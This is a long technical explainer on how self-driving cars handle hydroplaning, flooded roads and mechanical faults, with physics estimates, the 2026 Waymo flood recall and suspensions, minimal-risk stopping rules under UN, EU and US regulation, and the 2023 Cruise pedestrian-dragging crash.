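Here v is the speed in mph and p is the tyre pressure in psi. At 32 psi the tyre lifts at 59 mph, and at 24 psi it lifts at 51 mph.

Water that strikes an obstacle at speed v exerts a pressure of up to ½ρv², where ρ is the water's density, or about 340 kilopascals at 59 mph. The rule implies that the tyre lifts when about 64% of that pressure matches the air pressure inside it, which here is 220 kilopascals (32 psi). Load doesn't appear in the formula because a heavier load mainly enlarges the contact patch and leaves its pressure on the road about the same.

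NASA's interest was in aircraft, but Horne (1966) told US road officials in *Interactions Between a Pneumatic Tire and a Pavement Surface* that a supersonic airliner and a family car depend on their tyres for the same three basic functions. US rules require a car's warning light to come on when tyre pressure is 25% below the recommended level, which is 24 psi for a tyre that should be at 32 psi. Under NASA's rule relating hydroplaning speed to tyre pressure, the speed at which that tyre hydroplanes can therefore fall by almost 8 mph before a warning is required.

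The water's pressure grows with the square of speed, so a rough estimate of the share of the load it carries below the hydroplaning speed v_h is (v/v_h)². If grip falls in proportion, the stopping distance becomes

d = (v_h² / 2μg) × ln[1 / (1 − v²/v_h²)]

The table applies this to a worn tyre at 32 psi in water deeper than its tread. It assumes a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.5 wherever the rubber still touches the road.

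| Speed | Load carried by water | Effective μ | Stopping distance | Tightest possible bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 26% | 0.37 | 21 m | 50 m radius |
| 40 mph | 47% | 0.27 | 44 m | 120 m |
| 50 mph | 73% | 0.14 | 91 m | 380 m |
| 55 mph | 88% | 0.06 | 150 m | 1,050 m |

This is close to a worst case, since deep water rarely covers a whole stopping distance. But it shows that a planner can badly underestimate stopping distance if it relies on friction measured at a lower speed. If the software measured a μ of 0.37 at 30 mph and assumed the same grip at 55 mph, it would expect to stop in about 84 m instead of 150 m.

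### When the rule fails

The formula leaves out tread, water depth and road texture. *A systematic experimental investigation of significant parameters affecting model tire hydroplaning* measured their effects with model and small tyres. The hydroplaning speed rose considerably with tread depth, surface roughness and pressure, but only moderately with load. Water depth had surprisingly little effect. The speed varied roughly with the inverse sixth root of the depth, so doubling the depth lowered it by about 11% and a tenfold increase lowered it by about a third.

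Tread grooves let water escape from under the tyre. *Tires and Hydroplaning* ranks tread pattern geometry as the most important tyre factor. On a rough road, a tyre with grooves deeper than the water can stay in contact well above the speed given by NASA's rule. Water deeper than 1 mm was rare in the German data that Vilsan and colleagues cite, and even a car tyre at the US legal minimum has 1.6 mm of tread. This helps to explain why most drivers seldom experience full hydroplaning. The dangerous places are ruts, dips and blocked drains, where water collects to several times the usual depth.

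For trucks the rule is too optimistic. At 100 psi, a common pressure for truck tyres, it gives 104 mph, which suggests that trucks never hydroplane. That may be nearly true of a loaded truck. Under an empty trailer, however, the stiff tyre flattens much less, and its contact patch becomes short and wide. Water has less time to escape from a short patch and further to travel sideways. One later version of the rule includes the patch's length l and width w:

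v = 7.95√(p × l/w)

An empty trailer's tyre is predicted to hydroplane at 67 mph, an ordinary highway speed, if its contact patch is 1.4 times as wide as it is long. The trailer can then swing sideways while the tractor still grips. The tractor's wheel speeds would look normal, so the software also needs data from the trailer's wheels.

The same formula gives only 45 mph for a car tyre at 32 psi whose contact patch is as wide as it is long. NASA's 59 mph may therefore be too high for the wide tyres on many modern cars once they are worn.

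### Detecting a floating tyre

Wheel speeds give the earliest clear sign of hydroplaning. An undriven wheel slows down because water drags on the tyre and the road no longer turns it back up to speed. A driven wheel can speed up instead, because the motor meets almost no resistance.

Suppose an electric car is cruising at 65 mph with its front motor delivering 160 N·m to the front wheels. If both front tyres hydroplane, that torque spins up the wheels and the motor's rotor, which have a combined inertia of about 6 kg·m² at the wheels. The wheels accelerate at about 26 rad/s², so after 0.1 s they turn about 3% too fast, ten times the difference that a slightly soft tyre makes.

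The software still needs an accurate estimate of the car's speed. An ordinary car estimates this largely from its wheel speeds, so if all four wheels float and slow down together, the readings match but are all too low. An automated vehicle can also measure its speed with satellite positioning, lidar and cameras, which gives it an advantage over ordinary stability control as long as the rain doesn't stop those sensors from working.

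A second sign of hydroplaning is that the steering motor needs less current than usual to hold the front wheels in a bend, because floating tyres produce almost no torque that would straighten them. Steering also goes light on ice, but the car hardly needs to tell the two apart at first, because the right response to both is to avoid sudden commands.

### Why the software should do very little

Once the front tyres float, steering and braking have almost no effect until the tyres touch the road again. At 65 mph, a car crosses a 10 m puddle in a third of a second. On a straight road it keeps going straight, and the best response is usually to do nothing. In a bend of 400 m radius, a car whose tyres produced no sideways force would drift 0.12 m off its line across that puddle. Across a flooded stretch of 30 m it would drift about 1.1 m, which is enough to take it out of its lane.

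Ordinary lane-keeping software is dangerous during hydroplaning because it responds to drift by steering more, and the car can swerve when the tyres regain grip. If the software turned the front wheels an extra 4° for each metre the car was off its line, it would have added more than 4° by the end of the 30 m stretch, with no visible effect until the tyres touched the road again.

If the front wheels are 5° off the direction of travel when grip returns at 50 mph, the front tyres immediately reach their maximum sideways force, about 3,700 N for a 1,500 kg car on a wet road. This produces a yaw moment of about 5,200 N·m, more than three times that of the modelled front-tyre burst. If the rear tyres did not resist, the car would be turning at 12° a second within 0.1 s, about the fastest a wet road allows at that speed. The tail can then swing out.

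A controller that detects hydroplaning should therefore stop correcting the drift, hold the front wheels at the angle that suits the bend, and gently reduce the drive torque to zero. Electric cars need particular care because many brake with the motor as soon as the software reduces power. Motor braking equivalent to 0.1 g on the front axle could make floating front wheels stop spinning in little more than a second.

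In the model-tyre tests, a wheel that stopped turning didn't start again until the speed had dropped significantly below the point where it stopped. Pilots use a lower constant for a wheel that isn't turning, which gives a hydroplaning speed of about 50 mph at 32 psi instead of 59. A car slowing at 1 m/s² takes almost four seconds and 90 m to drop from 59 to 50 mph. During that time it slides on locked wheels, even though rolling tyres wouldn't lift at those speeds.

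### Braking the rear wheels and clearing the water

The front tyres push much of the water aside, so the rear tyres run through a shallower film. If the front tyres leave a quarter of the water behind, the rear tyres' hydroplaning speed rises by about 26% under the sixth-root relation, from 59 to 74 mph. This estimate is rough because it applies results from small tyres to full-size ones. But it suggests that at 65 mph the rear tyres may still be touching the road while the front ones float, and that braking one rear wheel could turn the car.

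Braking one rear wheel steers the car only slightly. At 65 mph, a rear tyre with about a quarter of its load still on the road can brake with perhaps 430 N. That produces a yaw moment of 350 N·m, enough to hold the car in a bend of 5 km radius. At 55 mph the radius falls to about 1.9 km. Rear braking could correct a small error in the car's heading, but it couldn't steer the car round a normal freeway bend. Braking also uses up grip that keeps the tail in line. The method depends on good rear tyres, and tyre makers already advise fitting the newer pair at the back, because a car whose rear tyres hydroplane first is likely to spin.

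Another approach is to clear the water before the tyre arrives. Horne, Yager and Taylor review air jets alongside rougher and grooved pavement as ways to improve wet traction. Horne and Joyner (1965), in *Pneumatic Tire Hydroplaning and Some Effects on Vehicle Performance*, concluded that treating the pavement just ahead of the tyre "shows promise". This early result is encouraging but far from a measured gain in a car's stopping distance.

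A water jet could do the same job. By a rough calculation, a film 5 mm deep brings 29 litres of water a second towards each front tyre at 65 mph. If the jet strikes the road half a metre ahead of the tyre, the water has 17 milliseconds to move 0.1 m sideways. A jet leaving its nozzle at 100 m/s would have to supply at least 1.7 litres a second per tyre. Ten litres would last the two front tyres three seconds, and the pump would have to deliver about 17 kW. Such a system could help a car across a few puddles but not through a long storm. It would also need advance warning of the water, and a car with that warning could usually slow down instead.

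### Slowing down before the water

Speed is the one factor the software controls completely. Slowing from 65 to 45 mph halves the water pressure under the tyre. Braking gently at 2 m/s², this takes 110 m and 4.5 s, so the vehicle has to start slowing well before the puddle.

A self-driving car often can't see a puddle 110 m ahead. From a camera 1.8 m above the road, a 10 m puddle starting at that distance takes up less than a tenth of a degree from top to bottom, which is a few pixels in a typical image. Even a good puddle detector would struggle with that at night or through spray. The software therefore has to slow the car for rain in general, before it detects standing water.

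A fleet operator can refine this rule by pooling its cars' reports of wheel slip and mapping dips and places where drains often block. It can also measure tyre tread and pressure at the depot every night, which few private owners do, and set a lower speed limit in rain for cars with worn tyres.

In very heavy rain, a safe speed may be so far below that of surrounding traffic that the best choice is to leave the highway or not start the trip. This choice falls under the car's operational design domain.

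### Deep water at low speed

Unlike hydroplaning, flooding is a hazard at any speed. An electric car weighing 2,200 kg, about the same as Waymo's Jaguar I-PACEs, might have its floor 17 cm above the road and an underside of about 7 m². Every 10 cm of water above floor level would then lift roughly 700 kg, so the car would float at a depth of about 48 cm if no water leaked in.

A current can move the car in water too shallow to float it. In 40 cm of water, the tyres would carry only about 590 kg of the car's weight and could resist a sideways push of about 2,900 N on wet asphalt. A current of 5 mph against the side of the car would overcome that. Brakes and steering can't help, because the weight on the tyres limits their grip. Stalling, damaged electrics and hidden holes in the road add to the danger.

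A self-driving car should slow down and carry on through 3 mm of water, but if the water is 40 cm deep it should stop before the edge or take another road. Software that treats all water as a slippery surface will make the wrong choice in a flood.

### The San Antonio incident and the recall

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept the car into a creek, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) placed the incident in San Antonio and reported that nobody was hurt.

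The sensors had worked, so the failure lay in the software's response. Waymo likewise reported in its filing that, on higher-speed roads, a car might slow but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. The filing gives no cause. The software may have treated stopping on a fast road as more dangerous, since another vehicle could hit the car from behind, but that is a guess.

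Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later. It covered all 3,791 of the company's vehicles that could drive without a human, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. On the day of the incident, the company had already restricted where and when the cars could run as an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when flood risk was higher.

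This remedy reduced the number of floods a car would meet but didn't change how the car would behave when it met one. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report describing one. No final remedy appears to have followed by early December.

### Atlanta and the May suspensions

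The interim remedy's weakness showed on 20 May, when more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush and an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) described footage of a car in water almost up to its headlights, deep enough, by the estimate above, to float a car until water leaks in. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that only one vehicle needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid".

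The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* called the earlier update a failed software patch. That is a fair description of the result, but the interim remedy depended on Waymo knowing when and where floods were likely. In Atlanta, flooding began before the National Weather Service issued any alert. Waymo said that such alerts were only one of its inputs. It didn't answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

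The most useful evidence comes from a passenger, AJC videographer Rachael Knudsen, whose car got stuck three times on a commute that took two and a half hours instead of about 20 minutes.

The first time, the car tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. A Waymo agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it entered a flooded road at normal speed, jerked, and stopped for five to ten minutes before driving out by itself. Finally, under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane and got stuck, although cars in the shallower left-hand lane got through easily. An agent reversed it out again. The app estimated a 54-minute wait for roadside help, and Knudsen left in an Uber with a human driver.

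These look like different failures. Entering water at normal speed suggests that the software either didn't detect the flood or took it for an ordinary wet road, as Knudsen herself assumed. In San Antonio, the car had detected the water and slowed. Under the bridge, the main error was probably poor judgement, because the car could have compared the two lanes by watching the traffic in them. The car park incident could have been a failure of detection or of judgement. Without the car's logs, nobody outside Waymo can be sure, and one passenger's account doesn't show how often each failure occurs.

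By 21 May Waymo had paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and service in San Antonio had been suspended since late April. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also listed Nashville. Service in Atlanta resumed after a week, and AJC (2026) reported that it had resumed in every city where Waymo had paused it.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told TTNews that a pause was the responsible short-term choice. In the long term, he said, a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does. He expected Waymo to need more data from flooded roads, probably collected with people driving or supervising.

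### San Francisco in November

Six months later, several cars in San Francisco made the opposite error. A storm flooded two lanes of Oak Street on the morning of 18 November. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other vehicles could still use. Julia Daniel, who filmed it, said the car was in the shallowest of the flooded lanes.

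Edward Frazer spent an hour and a half in a Waymo on a trip from North Beach to Mission Bay. He wrote that the car had pulled over more than ten times and that he could no longer reach the company's support staff. The car had presumably detected water repeatedly without finding an acceptable route.

Despite this caution, another car was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in The Machine Record, which compiles press reports. Human drivers also got stuck, and firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater near Alemany and Bayshore boulevards that morning. The water in part of the Mission District reached about three feet.

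Waymo told riders shortly after 11 a.m. that it had paused the service. The company said it had tracked the storm for hours and had already scaled back operations, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The Oak Street car had stopped at around 10:20, so scaling back did not prevent a car from blocking a road before the full pause.

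The company acted earlier the next time, closing its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before forecast storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The pause matched the advice to human drivers, since the mayor had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported an earlier pause after a flash flood warning. Such closures avoid both kinds of error, but they leave people without a ride when buses and trains may also be disrupted.

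### Judging how deep the water is

The cars in San Antonio and on Oak Street needed a good estimate of the water's depth. Both had apparently detected the water, so a better detector alone wouldn't have helped.

Suppose a car can safely cross 25 cm of still water, and its software estimates depth with a typical error of 10 cm that follows a bell curve. If the estimate is 15 cm, there is a 16% chance that the water is too deep. To keep that chance below 1%, the car could enter only water with an estimated depth of about 2 cm or less. It would stop at nearly every puddle, as Frazer's car seemed to. With a typical error of 3 cm, it could enter water with an estimated depth of up to 18 cm at the same risk.

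A more cautious threshold therefore leaves fewer cars stranded but more streets blocked. Waymo had good reason to prefer caution after San Antonio, which may explain how its cars behaved on Oak Street, although the company hasn't published how it changed the software. Reducing both problems would require a more accurate depth estimate.

Other vehicles can help a self-driving car judge whether a flooded road is passable. If the water reaches the hub of a 70 cm wheel on the car ahead, it is about 35 cm deep there. A lane that several ordinary cars have just crossed is probably passable for a similar car. Calculating the depth from a map of the dry road is much less reliable in moving water, because the water's surface slopes and the road underneath may have washed away. A car that can't rule out moving water should turn back even if the estimated depth is small.

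## Bringing a faulty vehicle to a safe stop

A car that stops short of a flooded lane avoids the water but may block the street. Any fault that ends a trip creates a similar problem, because the safest places to stop, such as a depot or a car park, usually take the longest to reach with damaged parts.

### The stopped state and the manoeuvre that reaches it

The term minimal risk condition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which also defines the driving levels. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that a person or the automated system brings a vehicle to, reducing the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The driving that gets it there is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, lists mechanical breakdown among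 the reasons for ending a trip.

The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because the definition requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that makes the risk as low as possible. A car stopped in the fast lane of a freeway at night can meet this definition and still be in danger. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society criticised the term as ambiguous in 2022. The newest United Nations rules use "mitigated risk condition" instead, which is closer to what the definition requires.

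Engineers distinguish three manoeuvres: a straight stop, in which the vehicle only brakes; an in-lane stop, in which it also steers to follow its lane; and a shoulder stop, in which it leaves the traffic lanes. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) classifies these manoeuvres, sets minimum requirements for the first two, and covers switching between types partway through. It applies to light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 and leaves out fault detection, according to the standards vendor iTeh Standards. The second part, on shoulder stops, was only a newly registered ISO project in August 2024. The published part does not cover heavy trucks, which have the most to gain from a tested shoulder stop.

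### Choosing where to stop

The right place to stop depends on the fault and the road. Connected Automated Driving, an online knowledge base, gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway, which might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, and a slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar, which might stop at once. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) likewise bases the behaviour on environmental and vehicle conditions. *Classification of Minimal Risk Maneuver for Automated Driving* (Yoshino, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2022) matches triggering conditions to suitable manoeuvres.

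Companies publish little about how their own software chooses. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Check whether the vehicle has just hit something. If a person could be underneath it, keep it still and call for help.
2. Work out what control remains. Without steering, brake in a straight line. With steering but no view to the side and rear, stop in the lane.
3. Estimate how far the vehicle can go before the fault gets worse, and subtract a margin.
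4. List the stopping places within that distance, and drop any that are occupied, too narrow, flooded, or just past a bend or crest.
5. For each remaining place, add the risk of driving there to the risk of standing there until help comes. Pick the lowest total.
6. Keep repeating the calculation until the vehicle has stopped, since the fault may worsen or another car may take the space.

Applied to the faults in earlier sections, this gives roughly the following choices on a freeway.

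| Fault | With a clear shoulder | Without a shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| One of two steering motors dead | Next exit, at reduced speed | Next exit, at reduced speed |
| Slow leak in a tyre | Next exit, if the pressure will last | Next exit, if the pressure will last |
| No drive | Coast to an exit or the shoulder | Coast to the widest place within reach |
| Burst tyre, vehicle under control | Shoulder, with gentle braking | Nearest wide place at low speed, or the lane |
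| Steering lost, brakes sound | Lane, or the shoulder if braking one side can steer that far | Lane |
| Driven axle locked | Wherever the vehicle comes to rest | Wherever the vehicle comes to rest |

Step 5 can be written as

R = h·d + n·p

where h is the chance of a crash per kilometre driven with the fault, d the distance to the stopping place, n the number of vehicles that pass while the stopped vehicle waits, and p the chance that each one hits it. Suppose 1,500 vehicles an hour use the lane and help takes an hour. If one driver in 100,000 fails to avoid a vehicle standing in the lane, the chance of a collision is 1.5%. If the figure for a vehicle on the shoulder is one in a million, the chance is 0.15%. Moving to the shoulder is then worthwhile as long as the extra driving adds less than 1.35 percentage points of crash risk. These probabilities are invented, and nobody seems to have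 published measured ones for driverless vehicles. But the formula shows why slow roadside help makes it worth driving further on a damaged vehicle.

Where a faulty vehicle can safely stop depends partly on whether it is carrying passengers, because they may get out. A person standing beside a car in a live lane is in more danger than one inside a car on the shoulder, and some passengers can't walk to safety. An empty truck can therefore wait in places that would be unacceptable for a robotaxi carrying a family. But under European Union rules, the software may not prioritise protecting people inside the vehicle over protecting people outside it.

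#### How long it takes to reach the shoulder

A gentle lane change with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² moves a car 3.7 m, one lane width, in

t = 2√(3.7 / 1) ≈ 3.8 s

At 65 mph the car covers about 112 m in that time. Reaching the right shoulder from the left lane of a three-lane freeway takes three such moves, or about 335 m, even if there is always a gap in traffic. Stopping in the lane at 4 m/s² takes 105 m and seven seconds. Based on the estimate for the 1,500 kg car, a car that steers with its brakes can barely produce 1 m/s² of lateral acceleration at 65 mph on a dry road. Steering this way also slows the car, so it might not reach the shoulder.

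#### Why the stop should be gentle

Hard braking passes the danger to the vehicle behind. Suppose a car follows the faulty one at 65 mph with a one-second gap (29 m), and its driver takes 1.5 s to react. If the faulty car slows at a_1, the following car needs a deceleration of

a_2 = v² / 2(v²/2a_1 + 29 − 1.5v)

to stop in time. When the faulty car brakes at 4 m/s², the one behind needs 4.6 m/s², which is firm but possible on a dry or moderately wet road. At 6 m/s², it needs about 7.6 m/s², nearly all the grip of dry asphalt. Anything harder makes a collision almost unavoidable, and a loaded truck in the same position would hit the car sooner.

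### What the rules demand

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the oldest of the current international rules. It covers Level 3 systems, which need a driver ready to take over, at speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads with a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to vehicles that drive themselves without supervision in set areas or between set hubs, so it fits robotaxis and driverless trucks more closely. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March. The amendment left the stopping rules unchanged and lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type only for automated valet parking.

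In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The other text is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement that the United States has joined.

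The US has no federal equivalent in force. Consumer Reports (2026) describes a framework that relies mainly on manufacturers certifying their own vehicles, with enforcement and defect investigations by NHTSA once the vehicles are on the road. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the global agreement are expected to start the process of adopting all or part of a new text, or to give notice that they can't. UN approval alone therefore does not change the rules for a Waymo car in Phoenix. California adds its own conditions through its Vehicle Code and Department of Motor Vehicles.

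| Rule | After a mechanical fault | Left to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Ask the driver to take over. Stop if there is no response after at least ten seconds. The system may stop at once after a severe failure | Which failures trigger an immediate stop |
| EU 2022/1426 | Detect the fault, judge whether the vehicle can still drive, and if not, stop in the safest possible place | Which faults the vehicle may keep driving with |
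| New UN rules | Reach a mitigated risk condition when necessary | How and where to stop |
| US federal | No specific stopping rule. The maker has to recall vehicles with safety defects | Nearly everything |
| California | The vehicle has to be capable of a complete stop if the technology fails and nobody takes over | Where and how to stop |

#### Burst tyres under Regulation No. 157

Regulation No. 157 is the most explicit about the faults in earlier sections. It defines a "severe vehicle failure" as one that would also affect a human driver, and gives loss of power, brake failure and sudden loss of tyre pressure as examples. The stop should aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². From 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), that takes

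36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 m

and about nine seconds. The figure is a ceiling on ordinary stops, so a vehicle with a ruined tyre can brake at 2 m/s² and take twice the distance. After a severe failure the system may also brake harder.

The regulation has two large gaps for a burst tyre. First, an immediate stop is optional, and the manufacturer declares which failures will trigger one. A system could ask the driver to take over and itself continue driving for ten seconds, covering 361 m at 130 km/h. The driver would then have to control a damaged car after a period of not driving. Second, the regulation allows for a system being unable to meet its usual requirements after a severe failure, so the requirement to stay in the lane may not apply when it is hardest to meet.

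A system may travel above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while bringing the vehicle to a stop, and it normally has to wait three seconds before starting the lane change. It should aim not to make a car approaching in the next lane brake harder than 3.7 m/s². The limit for an ordinary lane change is 3.0 m/s². If the shoulder is too narrow, the vehicle may stop on the lane marking.

#### Safety arguments instead of tests

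The EU regulation also requires a driverless vehicle's software to diagnose faults, tell occupants and remote staff about major failures immediately, and carry out the stop with whatever steering and braking remain. The vehicle must record the failure, the start of the manoeuvre and the moment it reaches the minimal risk condition. If regulators published these records, readers could answer many of the questions that Waymo's reports on lost wheels leave open.

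The new UN rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests and more on the company's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and monitoring in service, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. According to the site's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises draft guidance, the requirements set out when a vehicle must come to a safe stop, but not how it should do so or what the end state should be. A vehicle might stop in its lane, stop on the shoulder, leave the highway or drive to the nearest parking space.

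That flexibility is sensible because no fixed rule would suit both a locked axle and a slow leak, but the reporting requirements are weak. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out in April that companies need not report a stop in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other traffic on the way there. The draft required a report when the vehicle failed to reach the condition, so a car that stopped just past a blind crest would count as a success. Regulators would then have little data on whether companies choose good places to stop.

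Consumer Reports made a similar request of NHTSA. It wants crash reports to state whether a relevant system failed, whether the vehicle began a minimal risk manoeuvre and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants companies to report miles driven. It argued that a safety case could become a paperwork exercise without independent assessment.

### How a stopped vehicle causes harm

A driver approaching at 65 mph who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 114 m to stop. Low-beam headlights often don't light up a dark object that far ahead, so at night the driver depends on the stopped vehicle's own lights, which a power supply fault can put out. Bends and crests shorten the view in daylight too, so step 4 of the procedure excludes stopping places just beyond them.

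A stopped vehicle also creates a queue. Suppose a three-lane freeway carries 4,500 vehicles an hour and has a capacity of 2,000 per lane. If one lane is blocked, 500 more vehicles arrive each hour than can get through. Waymo's app estimated a 54-minute wait for roadside help for a stranded rider in Atlanta. In that time, the queue would grow to about 450 vehicles and stretch back about a kilometre, even with vehicles packed closely across three lanes. Drivers who reach the end of the queue at full speed face the same stopping problem, and an ambulance may be stuck in the queue.

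Traffic is slower on city streets, so a collision with a stopped car is usually less severe, but a single stopped car can block a narrow street. When a storm or a mass event stops many cars at once, as on 4 July in San Francisco, the overall result may be terrible even if each car stops in a reasonable place. Each car's software would need data on where the others had stopped and have to keep at least one lane open for fire engines.

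Continuing to drive isn't always better than stopping in the lane. Kodiak's truck stopped in its lane with a ruined steer tyre, which was the right choice on an empty test track and might also be right on a highway if the truck could no longer steer reliably to the shoulder. Software is dangerous when it treats any one manoeuvre as the safe default.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), causing severe injuries, according to Fortune (2024).

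Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported the main findings. The pedestrian fell out of view of the lidar, and the car's left wheel ran over her before it stopped. The software classified the impact as a side collision instead of a frontal one, so the car tried to move out of traffic, reaching 7.7 mph, when it should have stayed where it was. It had little to gain by moving because it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but it had misjudged its position and failed to recognise this.

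#### A wheel on a person's leg

The car did detect a problem with its wheels. The Autopian quotes a report on the episode by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise also hired. The left rear wheel was spinning on top of the pedestrian's leg at a different speed from the other wheels. A diagnostic classified the mismatch as a failed wheel-speed sensor, which shut the car down. Otherwise the software could have moved the car as much as 100 feet in search of a place to stop.

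The first wrong diagnosis set the car moving, and the second stopped it about 80 feet short of its limit. The second doesn't count as a success, because the response to a broken sensor only happened to be right for a trapped person. If the software had tolerated the loss of one sensor better, as a fail-operational design should, the car might have kept going.

The system correctly detected a discrepancy (the residual) but attributed it to the wrong fault (an error of isolation). The timing should have made the sensor explanation suspect. If a wheel-speed sensor fails on its own once in 100,000 hours, the chance that it fails in a particular ten seconds is about one in 36 million. An impact can damage a sensor, which makes a failure at that moment less improbable, but it also makes it much more likely that something is under the car. A diagnosis that started from the recent collision would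 have included an object under the wheel as a possible cause, and the safe response to that is to stay still until someone has looked.

Most fault detectors are designed to detect failed parts, not a person under the car. Cameras or other sensors aimed at the ground beneath the car would help, since its roof-mounted sensors may lose sight of anyone lying close to it.

#### What the investigations cover

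Cruise chose and paid for both investigations, but the technical findings are unflattering to the company, which makes them more believable. They are also consistent with Cruise's recall. On 7 November 2023 the company told regulators that its collision-detection software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay still, including after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. The recall covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

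The account of how Cruise and its owner, General Motors, handled the aftermath is less complete. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The state said this was partly because the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, as Cruise acknowledged in a statement. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that General Motors was a client of Quinn Emanuel, and that the firm's report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'.

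The EU regulation doesn't fully settle what a car should do after a traffic accident. The system has to aim to stop and then aim to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. A maker could read that as permission to stop and then move somewhere better, which is what the Cruise car attempted. The system or staff must check the car before it resumes normal operation, but apparently not before the manoeuvre. A rule that the car must stay still until its underside has been checked would be clearer. It would also leave more cars blocking lanes after minor bumps, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is to risk dragging someone.

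### What remote staff can do

Remote staff can't react fast enough to control a vehicle when a tyre bursts. Even someone already watching the right video feed would need perhaps 1.5 s to react, and the network might add 0.2 s. At 65 mph the vehicle travels about 49 m in that time, and the hatchback with a burst front tyre and straight wheels would already have crossed the lane line. The vehicle therefore has to stop itself, and remote staff can help once it's stationary or nearly so.

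Under the EU regulation, a remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the car proposes while it is standing still, change its route, or ask it to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. After the stop, the operator may ask the car to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using whatever still works. The operator may not drive the car, and its own system controls every movement. At 6 km/h, clearing a 50 m junction takes 30 seconds, so a car that still has drive can get off a railway crossing, but one with a broken half-shaft cannot.

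A person beside the vehicle can do slightly more. They may drive it manually to recover it, also at no more than 6 km/h, and may use a remote control from up to 10 m away if the vehicle is in direct sight.

Remote staff also need to attend to passengers. The EU regulation requires an audiovisual link to the operator, if the safety concept includes one, and cameras that show the inside and surroundings of the car. Passengers must be able to request a stop and get out once the car is stationary.

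Remote help requires a connection and enough staff. A small team can handle ordinary faults because they arrive one at a time. A flood or a phone outage affects a whole fleet at once, so remote help can fail from a single cause, as two identical steering channels can. The only defence is for each car to be able to choose a tolerable stopping place by itself.

### Warning devices for driverless trucks

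When a heavy truck stops on a US highway or its shoulder for any reason other than normal traffic, federal rules require the driver to switch on the hazard lights and put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the driver places these about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. At 65 mph, the furthest one gives an approaching driver about two seconds more warning than the truck itself.

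A driverless truck has nobody to set out the warning triangles that federal rules require when a truck stops on a highway. Aurora and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration in 2023 to allow flashing beacons on the cab instead. The agency refused at the end of 2024, and Aurora sued. In October 2025 the agency granted a waiver for the beacons, initially for three months, so long-term use depends on renewals or a change to the rules.

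Beacons come on as the truck slows, whereas a driver may take several minutes to walk back with the triangles, and walking along a freeway shoulder is dangerous. On a straight road at night, a bright beacon on the cab is probably visible from much further away than a triangle placed 200 feet behind the truck.

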